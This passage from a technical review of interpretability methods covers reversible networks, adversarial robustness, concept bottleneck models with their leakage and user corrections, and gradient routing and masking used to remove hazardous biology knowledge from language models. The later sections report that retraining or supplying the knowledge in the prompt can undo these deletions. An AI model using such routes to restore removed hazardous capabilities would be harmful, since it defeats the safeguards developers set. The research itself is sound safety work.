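3. Knowing z_n doesn't make the scores more informative: I_D′(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I_D′(y;z_s). This excludes cases where the two parts are informative only in combination, as when the class depends on whether two coin tosses match.

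The first two assumptions imply that z_n carries no class information in the changed data. It follows that

$$I_{D'}(y;x) = I_{D'}(y;z_s|z_n) \le I_{D'}(y;z_s) \le I_{D'}(y;x)$$

where the last step holds because the network computes the scores from x. Both ends are the same, so the scores hold all the class information in the changed picture. The theorem as printed goes further and equates the information in the scores with that in the *training* pictures. The proof doesn't support this, and it can't be true in general, since a change that blurs every digit beyond recognition leaves nothing for the scores to hold.

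A classifier can also be wrong when its scores contain enough information to identify the digit. If a change in the data swaps the typical scores for 3 and 8, the scores still identify every digit, but the classifier gets every 3 and 8 wrong.

### Digits with a planted clue

To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues added clues to the training digits. In one data set, the position of a single extra pixel revealed the digit, and the test pictures lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test pictures had random textures. The table shows the error rates with the clue intact and with it removed or randomized.

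| Network and loss | Pixel present | Pixel removed | Texture matches | Texture random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Reversible, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Reversible, independence cross-entropy | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

The paper reports improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but these are relative to an ordinary ResNet. With the same reversible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. The remaining errors are large. Without the extra pixel, the test pictures are ordinary handwritten digits, and a reversible network trained on such digits gets only 0.39% of them wrong.

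The loss probably explains this. In training, the pixel and the texture predict the class just as the digit's shape does, so the nuisance classifier can use any of them. The network therefore has to remove the shape and the pixel or texture from z_n and put them in the scores. Nothing in the loss makes the scores depend more on the shape than on the pixel or texture.

The theorem's first assumption also failed in practice. On ordinary digits, a new classifier trained on z_n after the independence training was wrong 27.70% of the time, whereas guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that z_n still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of information about the class. Training had therefore removed at most about half of this information, although Jacobsen and colleagues say it removed most of it.

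As with any probe, this figure is only a minimum. The same problem affects training, because the nuisance classifier gives a lower bound on I(y;z_n), and the network can reduce the bound without reducing the information. InfoGAN could rely on this kind of bound because it was trained to increase mutual information.

As a second check, Jacobsen and colleagues gradually replaced one digit's z_n with another's. After ordinary training, this turned the first digit into the second, while after independence training it changed only the handwriting style. Zemel concludes in his November 2019 slides that the new loss makes invariance-based attacks impossible. Sample pictures are not enough to support that claim, given how much class information remained in z_n.

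### Protection against small changes

Zemel also warns in his slides that making a classifier less sensitive to small changes may make it more invariant to important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

The usual defence trains a classifier to give the same answer for every picture within a distance ε of a training picture. This is correct only if all those pictures show the same thing. Suppose that a change of size 0.35 can turn a 3 into a 5, and that a harmless change of size 0.38 makes an undefended classifier misread the same 3. The harmless change can still cause an error if ε is 0.3, but if ε is 0.4, the classifier is trained to call the 5 a 3. A distance that always agreed with human judgement would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove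 that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

The researchers made their test pictures by moving each digit towards a similar-looking training picture of another digit, and one of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people saw a different digit in 37% of the automatically altered pictures and 88% of the hand-edited ones. With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of the pictures in which people saw a different digit. The labels of a network trained to withstand changes of that size matched on none of them.

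One of the defended classifiers was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly, whatever changes of up to 0.4 an attacker made. It agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered pictures and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the picture is changed.

Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data increased the networks' agreement with people, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

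These findings concern the classifier's final answer after a limited change to a picture, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues allow any change that keeps every class score the same. The same training can affect these two kinds of invariance differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that it is *harder* to find two differently labelled pictures with nearly identical scores when the network is robust.

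Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other vision task had classifiers that could withstand large changes. They expected the trade-off to appear in other tasks as defences improved, and there are now signs of it in photographs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within the standard limit of 8/255 per pixel sometimes changed what people saw in small colour photographs, for example from a house to a road. The standard benchmark counts the classifier's new answer as an error even when a person would give the same one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether protection against small changes also helps with large changes that leave the classifier's answer the same.

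### Separate parts and new conditions

Zemel suggested in the abstract of a 2020 talk that structured representations "may also improve out-of-distribution generalization", meaning performance on data unlike the training data. Funke, Vicol and colleagues, including Zemel and Bethge, tested this idea with correlated attributes in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021). They gave each labelled attribute its own subspace and compared three training objectives.

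The simplest case has two attributes with a correlation of 0.8, each measured with some noise. The table shows how much of the variation in the attributes each method explained, first on similar data and then on data without the correlation.

| Objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the attributes | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the subspaces independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
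| Also make them conditionally independent | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The plain method estimates each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other attribute's measurement. This compensates for the noise as long as the attributes stay correlated. Enforcing full independence does worse on both data sets because it conflicts with that correlation.

Conditional independence is a weaker requirement. For glasses and age, it means that once the glasses label is known, the glasses subspace gives no further information about the age subspace, and likewise once the age label is known. The subspaces may depend on each other only to the extent that the attributes do. To enforce this, Funke and colleagues use a shuffling adversary like the Flexibly Fair VAE's, but they shuffle only among people with the same label.

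They also trained classifiers on celebrity photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women didn't. The plain classifier misjudged 49% of the unsmiling men, and the one with conditional independence misjudged 25%. So separating attributes can help in new conditions, but this method needs labels for the attributes, which must have distinct categories, and someone must decide in advance which correlations the classifier should ignore. For the textured digits, it would need texture labels, which independence cross-entropy doesn't use.

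In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) address shortcuts without attribute labels. Much like Jacobsen and colleagues, they argue that once a classifier can fit most training examples confidently with a shortcut, such as the background, cross-entropy does little to make it learn other features. They instead train a generative model to estimate p(x|y), the probability of the entire input given each class, and choose the class with the highest p(x|y)p(y).

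This did better than the four classifiers it was compared with on all five tests with changed data or rare groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 79.4%. On tissue images from a hospital not used in training, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. On CelebA, the gain over the best alternative was only half a point. On online comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

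Li and colleagues also trained a standard text classifier to predict the words of each comment without knowing its class. Accuracy on the worst group barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%, while the generative classifier reached 61.4%. Learning about the whole input is therefore not enough if the classifier can still base its decision on a small part of it. The reversible networks are an extreme case, since they retain everything about a picture but ignore most of it when choosing a class.

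Generative classifiers must evaluate the input once for every class, and Li and colleagues call the computation required with image models "impractically high". In a simplified simulation, generative classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on both familiar and changed data when the feature that defines the class was noisy. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) shows that even a nearly perfect generative model isn't guaranteed to reject pictures altered by an attacker. Generative classifiers also don't give users a separate part of the representation to read or edit.

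Two papers report better generalisation from codes with separate parts. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), classifiers trained on a separated code generalised better than classifiers trained on an entangled one, and the difference was larger in a harder test. In *GDLAM* (2026), a robot-action model with a code divided into four groups had the lowest error on familiar data, and its error rose least on unfamiliar data.

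The wider evidence on whether disentanglement helps with new conditions or new combinations of concepts is less consistent. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes earlier findings as often "mixed or limited". It argues that a model can handle unseen combinations only if it represents the concepts as perpendicular directions that add together. Even if this structure is necessary, it may not be sufficient, so imposing it on a network might not improve generalisation.

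## Can a user correct a model by editing the concepts behind its answer?

The bank employee can check a refused loan by correcting attributes only if the attributes have names and the model's answer depends on nothing else. A *concept bottleneck model* aims to meet both conditions. One of its layers holds one number per named concept, and the model computes its answer from that layer alone.

The idea predates modern deep learning, but early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k numbers, one for each concept, and training that layer on concept labels. An encoder g predicts the concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x), and a second part f predicts the label from those concepts, ŷ = f(ĉ). The model needs concept labels only during training.

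There are two losses, one for wrong labels (L_Y) and one for wrong concepts (L_C), and three ways to combine them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to the concepts that g predicts, mistakes included.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

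With a small λ, joint training approaches an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a raven from three concepts: black feathers (c₁), a large body (c₂) and a shaggy throat (c₃). Its last layer is linear:

$$s = 2c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 - 3.5$$

The answer is "raven" when s is above 0. In one photograph, a raven is far away and looks small, so the encoder returns (1, 0.1, 1). The score is 2 + 0.2 + 1 − 3.5 = −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% probability of a raven, and the model gives the wrong answer. A birdwatcher who saw that the bird was large replaces the 0.1 with 1. The score becomes 2 + 2 + 1 − 3.5 = 1.5, the probability rises to 82%, and the answer changes to "raven".

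The birdwatcher can also use the layer to test whether the answer depends on a particular concept. Setting the throat concept to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, so the corrected answer doesn't depend on the throat.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the grade and the share of birds misidentified.

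| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Adding the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on knees but reduced it somewhat on birds. It also made the concepts easier to read from the network. On birds, the independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the species, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of them and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%.

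To simulate an expert, they replaced predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting just two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts together (all the wing colours at once, for example), taking the groups in random order. Accuracy rose little until several groups had been corrected. Independent training gained the most from corrections, because its last layer had learned from true concepts. Corrections didn't help after joint training with a small λ. With λ = 0.01, they made the knee grades slightly worse.

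The bird results overstate how well the method works, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They gave every bird of a species the same concept values, chosen by majority vote, so correcting a concept partly reveals the species. Real experts would also make mistakes when correcting concepts.

### Hidden information in a named score

The general cause of the failure at λ = 0.01 is *leakage*, which occurs when a concept score contains information that its name doesn't cover. Leakage is possible because a score is usually a number, either between 0 and 1 or unbounded, which can hold more information than a yes or no.

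Suppose joint training has produced a model that scores "black feathers" at 1.0 for ravens and 0.6 for crows. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. If the last layer computes s = 10c₁ − 8, where c₁ is the "black feathers" score and a positive s means "raven", ravens get 2 and crows get −2, so every prediction is right. A user then looks at a crow, agrees that its feathers are black and sets the score to 1. This correct edit changes the prediction to "raven", because the score also encoded the species.

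Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained an encoder to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values are always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores vary with how much each digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which is a clue to which digit it is.

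Joint training makes the problem worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model's bottleneck included only two of them. The best possible AUROC from the true values of those two is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

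Rounding every score to 0 or 1 gives a *hard* bottleneck, which leaves much less room for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should without leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even hard concepts can leak. On handwritten digits, a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the data than one might expect. Hard concepts also reduce accuracy when the list is incomplete, since the model can't make up for what is missing.

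### Measuring leakage

The obvious test is to correct the concepts and see whether accuracy falls. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a more direct measure. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

This is the information that the predicted concept gives about the label beyond what the true concept gives. In the example with equal numbers of crows and ravens, every bird has black feathers, so the true concept carries no information about the species. The score carries one bit, which is enough to identify the species, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

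Measuring accuracy alone can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on a synthetic task, one with concept scores between 0 and 1 and the other with unbounded scores. Both got over 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels right. When all the concepts were replaced by their true values, the first model's label accuracy did not drop, while the second's fell to about 70%. Across eight settings, including birds and skin lesions, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure.

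They also traced higher leakage to a small λ, unbounded scores, and a last layer too simple for the task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a larger λ wasn't generally enough to prevent this.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a bottleneck is good, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four designs, and one scored almost zero on both (0.0017 and 0.0000). That design predicts the label from the image instead of its concepts, so nothing leaks through them. A user therefore needs to test both for hidden information and for whether corrections change the answer.

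### Three ways to recover accuracy

Most concept lists used in practice are incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Researchers have tried to recover the lost accuracy by representing each concept with more dimensions, adding a channel that isn't tied to named concepts, and generating longer concept lists automatically.

**Concept embeddings.** Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector in place of a single number. For every input, the network computes two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The last layer receives the mixture

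$$\hat c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

If the model gives "large body" a probability p of 0.1, the last layer gets mostly c⁻. A user who corrects this sets p to 1, and the last layer then gets only c⁺. During training, the method corrects each concept with a probability of 0.25 so that the last layer learns to respond to corrections.

This recovered the accuracy. On celebrity photographs with six concepts and 256 classes, the model was about 5% more accurate than a network without concepts. Simulated user corrections also improved the model, and it was robust to a few wrong ones.

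But six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so a hard bottleneck could give at most 64 different answers. Any finer distinction must come from other information in the vectors, which the network computes from the photograph. Parisini and colleagues found that accuracy rose with how much information the vectors contained about the label, not with concept accuracy. They also cite the original bird experiments, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged.

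Corrections are a weaker test here too. On two of five data sets, the vector for a concept's true state contained more information about the label than the vector for its false state. Correcting a concept can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. The vectors made the model more accurate, but an improved answer no longer guarantees that the correction worked through the concept's meaning.

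The second approach adds numbers with no assigned meaning alongside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these hybrid models were accurate, but that correcting the named concepts had little effect because the model could use the extra numbers instead. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an extra number didn't reliably capture a concept missing from the named ones, and sometimes held information about the named concepts.

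Ismail and colleagues (2024) added a penalty against this in their concept bottleneck generative models, which produce data such as images instead of labels. The penalty pushes the unnamed vectors to be orthogonal to the named ones, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which applies a bottleneck to the language model Steerling-8B. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same idea and minimises the absolute cosine similarity between the two.

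An unnamed channel can carry a copy of a named concept even when the two are orthogonal. If the named vector is (a, 0) and the unnamed one is (0, a), they are always perpendicular, yet each determines the other. Setting the named vector to (0, 0) leaves a in the unnamed channel, where the rest of the model can use it. If the concepts really are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend instead reducing the mutual information between the named and unnamed parts, as Klys and colleagues did for faces. An unnamed channel can supply information missing from the list of named concepts, but those concepts then no longer account for the whole answer.

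**Concepts without hand labels.** The third approach uses a language model to propose concepts for a task and a model trained on images and text, such as CLIP, to score how well each picture matches each concept. Other bottlenecks take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Avoiding hand labels makes long lists of concepts easy to produce, but such models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026).

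The guarantee is also weaker, because there are few or no labels to check that a score matches its name. Parisini and colleagues expect these models to leak like other sequentially trained ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

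### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because a model without leakage can't be accurate if its concepts don't contain everything relevant to the label. He calls leakage "benign" when the model stays accurate and still improves as users correct its concepts, and proposes training models to do well when all their concepts have been corrected. He accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change, and that hidden shortcuts are a legitimate concern.

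Parisini and colleagues describe a case where editing a concept may not correct the model as intended. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread isn't one of the concepts, so the model may encode information about it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also alters that information, which changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

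Which side is right depends on what the user wants from a correction. Someone identifying birds may care only that answers improve on average. The bank employee has to justify a single refusal, and an average improvement doesn't show that the refusal was based on the listed attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong for a hard bottleneck, which computes its answer entirely from the listed concepts. The answer may be worse, but the employee can see how the model reached it.

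### Which concepts to correct first

A user won't check all 112 concepts. In the raven example, correcting the size changes the answer's score by 1.8, while changing the throat score from 0.9 to 1 would change it by only 0.1. A good order for checking concepts therefore depends on how wrong each concept's score is likely to be and how much the answer depends on it.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tuned two such policies on validation data for birds and chest X-rays. "Greedy" uses one fixed order, and "CooP" ranks concepts with a formula that has three adjustable weights. Parisini and colleagues describe CooP as state of the art but say it requires a lot of computation when there are many concepts. A policy could also use their leakage scores, which indicate how risky it is to correct each concept.

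Recent tests of corrections mostly involve no people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a written description of the image as its bottleneck, reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from "human intervention". The experimenters took images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each description. Choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, which a real user doesn't know. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a useful control that raises the same number of concept scores, but for shuffled concepts, to check whether any gain depends on the concepts' meaning.

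### Do people make useful corrections?

People also edit concepts for reasons other than fixing a mistake. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of the edits were of this kind, as were nearly 75% of the edits by lay people using an accurate model. The researchers think participants were learning how the model behaved. One reason is that the experts made fewer edits over time, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the experts had lost interest.

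In the largest test, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 705 people across two studies. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of six concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received one of four levels of support.

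| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where it is less clear whether a concept applies, they changed 22% and 9%. Edits were associated with better decisions only for sparrows, where accuracy was 88% on edited items and 79% on the others. For emails, it was 82% and 83%.

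The evidence that editing itself helps is weak. People who could edit concepts were at most one percentage point more accurate than people who could only see them, and neither group did significantly better overall than people who saw only the label. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049), but people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

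Seeing the concepts did help people judge emails that the model got wrong. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The sparrow experiment had favourable conditions, since the researchers picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand.

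## Can a chosen concept be given a fixed place in a network?

A concept bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts loses accuracy or becomes prone to leakage. A developer who cares about only one concept, such as dangerous knowledge of viruses, could instead give that concept a known place during training and leave the rest of the network unconstrained. Researchers have tried using a set of weights, a direction in the code or a few reserved numbers as that place.

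### Controlling which weights an example updates

Networks learn by *backpropagation*. The training program works backwards from the loss to find each weight's *gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and a mask of 0 blocks it, so whoever sets the masks decides which part of the network learns from which data.

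If a is a layer's output and m the mask, the next layer receives

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" returns a unchanged, but the program treats that output as a constant when it computes gradients. The sum therefore always equals a, and the mask changes what the network learns from an example without changing the network's output for that example.

Suppose a network has two hidden values, h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x, and outputs h₁ + h₂. The weights start at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.3. For a sentence about California, x = 1 and the correct output is 1. The network outputs 0.5, so with the loss ½(output − 1)², both weights have a gradient of −0.5. An ordinary update with a step size of 0.4 raises each weight by 0.2. If the gradients are first multiplied by the mask (1, 0), the update raises w₁ to 0.4 and leaves w₂ at 0.3. Repeating the masked update moves w₁ toward 0.7 and the output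 toward 1. Deleting h₁ then lowers the output to 0.3, the value of h₂, which the masked training did not change.

Cloud and colleagues first used this to split the 32-number code of an autoencoder for handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. Extra penalties kept the numbers small and the two halves uncorrelated. To check the split, the researchers trained a new decoder on the bottom half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4, for which it drew almost the same picture every time.

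The penalties were essential, because without them the errors from the bottom half were about equal for the two groups of digits. An encoder trained only on digits 5 to 9, with no penalty and no routing, encoded the other digits just as well, so leaving a class out of the training data doesn't stop the encoder from representing it. A similar experiment on photographs in 100 classes also produced a split but significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

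### One number for California and a region for virology

In a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a vector called the *residual stream*. The individual numbers in this vector usually have no recognisable meaning. Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Whenever the next token (a word or part of a word) was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every number in the stream except the first.

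After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that first number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks had applied only to "California". Shifting the number by −30 after layer 10 made California come up in four of five sample texts, often clumsily, compared with none of the five texts without the shift. The samples show that the number affects the output, but they don't rule out a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the stream.

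A concept with its own region can also be deleted. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they set those units to zero. This step alone raised the loss more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on the target, a set of texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69).

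The deletion became selective only after 32 steps of repair training on web pages. The researchers then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on two of the biology texts. The loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web pages. It was 0.17 higher even when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the deletion had affected more than those words. But an increase of 0.18 is modest, equivalent to a drop of about 17% in the probability the model gives to a typical correct token.

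### Why unlabelled data can settle in the same region

The masks for "California" also affected "Oregon", and masks for 20 tokens affected virology as a whole. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They suggest that routed data create useful features in the chosen region and that these features also help with related data, so the network is less likely to learn them elsewhere.

The two-weight network shows how this could work. Suppose an unlabelled sentence about California arrives once w₁ has reached 0.7. The answer is already 1, so every gradient is zero and w₂ does not change, even though no mask protects it. If the sentence had arrived earlier, it would have changed both weights. If both weights start at 0 and labelled and unlabelled sentences alternate from the beginning, w₁ receives about twice as many updates as w₂, so w₁ ends near 0.67 and w₂ near 0.33. Deleting h₁ then removes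 about two-thirds of the answer. If the labelled sentences were filtered out instead, the network could eventually learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones.

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption with a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added 64 units to each of five layers, routed words typical of these stories to the new units, and deleted the units after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method raised the loss on such stories more than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

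The study also included an older design, in which each story passes through only one of two separate regions. It failed unless every forest story had a label. This fits the explanation, because the unused region can't reduce the error, so the one in use still has to learn.

Routing made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. In a story about a girl called Lily, the edited model wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

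Routing can also separate behaviours. In a simple grid game, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach either of two squares, a diamond or a ghost, and routed what it learned about each to a separate module. In most games, the training program could detect that the agent had reached a square but not which one. With labels available for 5% of the squares, switching off the ghost module produced an agent about as good as those other methods produced with labels for 30%. The agent still walked onto the ghost square when that was the shortest way to the diamond.

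### Masking compared with filtering

Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data is the obvious alternative, but it requires accurate labels. One published classifier had to flag over 8% of the training data to catch 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, and only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite this example and propose *selective gradient masking*, a variant of gradient routing that reserves some weights in every layer and follows three rules:

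- Text with a confident label for the unwanted topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently about something else passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, and updates only the other weights.
- All remaining text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The second rule prepares the network for losing the region, so the deletion does less damage to performance on other text. Cloud and colleagues masked gradients at a layer's output, which disturbed the gradients of earlier weights and left the weights just after that point open to updates from unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues instead computed all gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero.

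Researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

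The gradients partly explain the low leakage. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did, as absorption predicts. But it also changed the other weights nearly as much as English did, so the size of the updates can't fully explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

In the more realistic test, the researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers converted each loss into a penalty, the share of its training computation that an ordinary model could skip and still reach the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

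| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered runs used the freed training steps for more text on other topics. Masking removed the most biology knowledge. An ordinary model needs 1% of its computation to match what remained after masking, against 4% or 5% for the filters. At any given loss on related sciences during training, masking also had the highest loss on biology, so Shilov and colleagues say it offers a better trade-off.

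Someone who mainly wants to keep medicine and chemistry might still prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and did much less damage to those subjects. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering may be practical in this setting. They argue for masking because much larger models could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, but they did not test models of that size. They also measured only how well the models predict text, not what people could do with the models' help.

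Deleting a prepared region removed knowledge far more durably than suppressing it in a finished model. The researchers retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 350 steps after masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering, but only 50 after RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's representations of the unwanted topic. The masked model recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial. The researchers also expect that a user could get around the deletion by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

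A developer could keep the region for vetted users, such as medical researchers, and delete it for everyone else. But the settings that removed biology best also prevented the model from learning it properly, with a penalty of 85% even before the deletion. Looser masks reduced the penalty before deletion to 30% but made the deletion less thorough, with a penalty of 88% afterward instead of 99%.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. General text updates only the original experts and can't use the removable ones. The routers learn from both kinds of text. The paper argues that hazardous knowledge in the original experts then decays because training no longer reinforces it. But the parts of the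 model that all tokens share stay frozen, so this training can't remove any hazardous knowledge stored there.

### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Gradient routing determines where the network learns a concept but not how it arranges the concept within that region. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction itself in advance. They demonstrate this on small autoencoders for colours. The input is the amount of red, green and blue, and the code has four or five numbers, which the encoder scales so that the code z always has length 1. Training minimises

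$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda_s\,\underset{i\ne j}{\text{mean}}\,(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100} + \lambda_c\,\ell\,(1 - z\cdot v)$$

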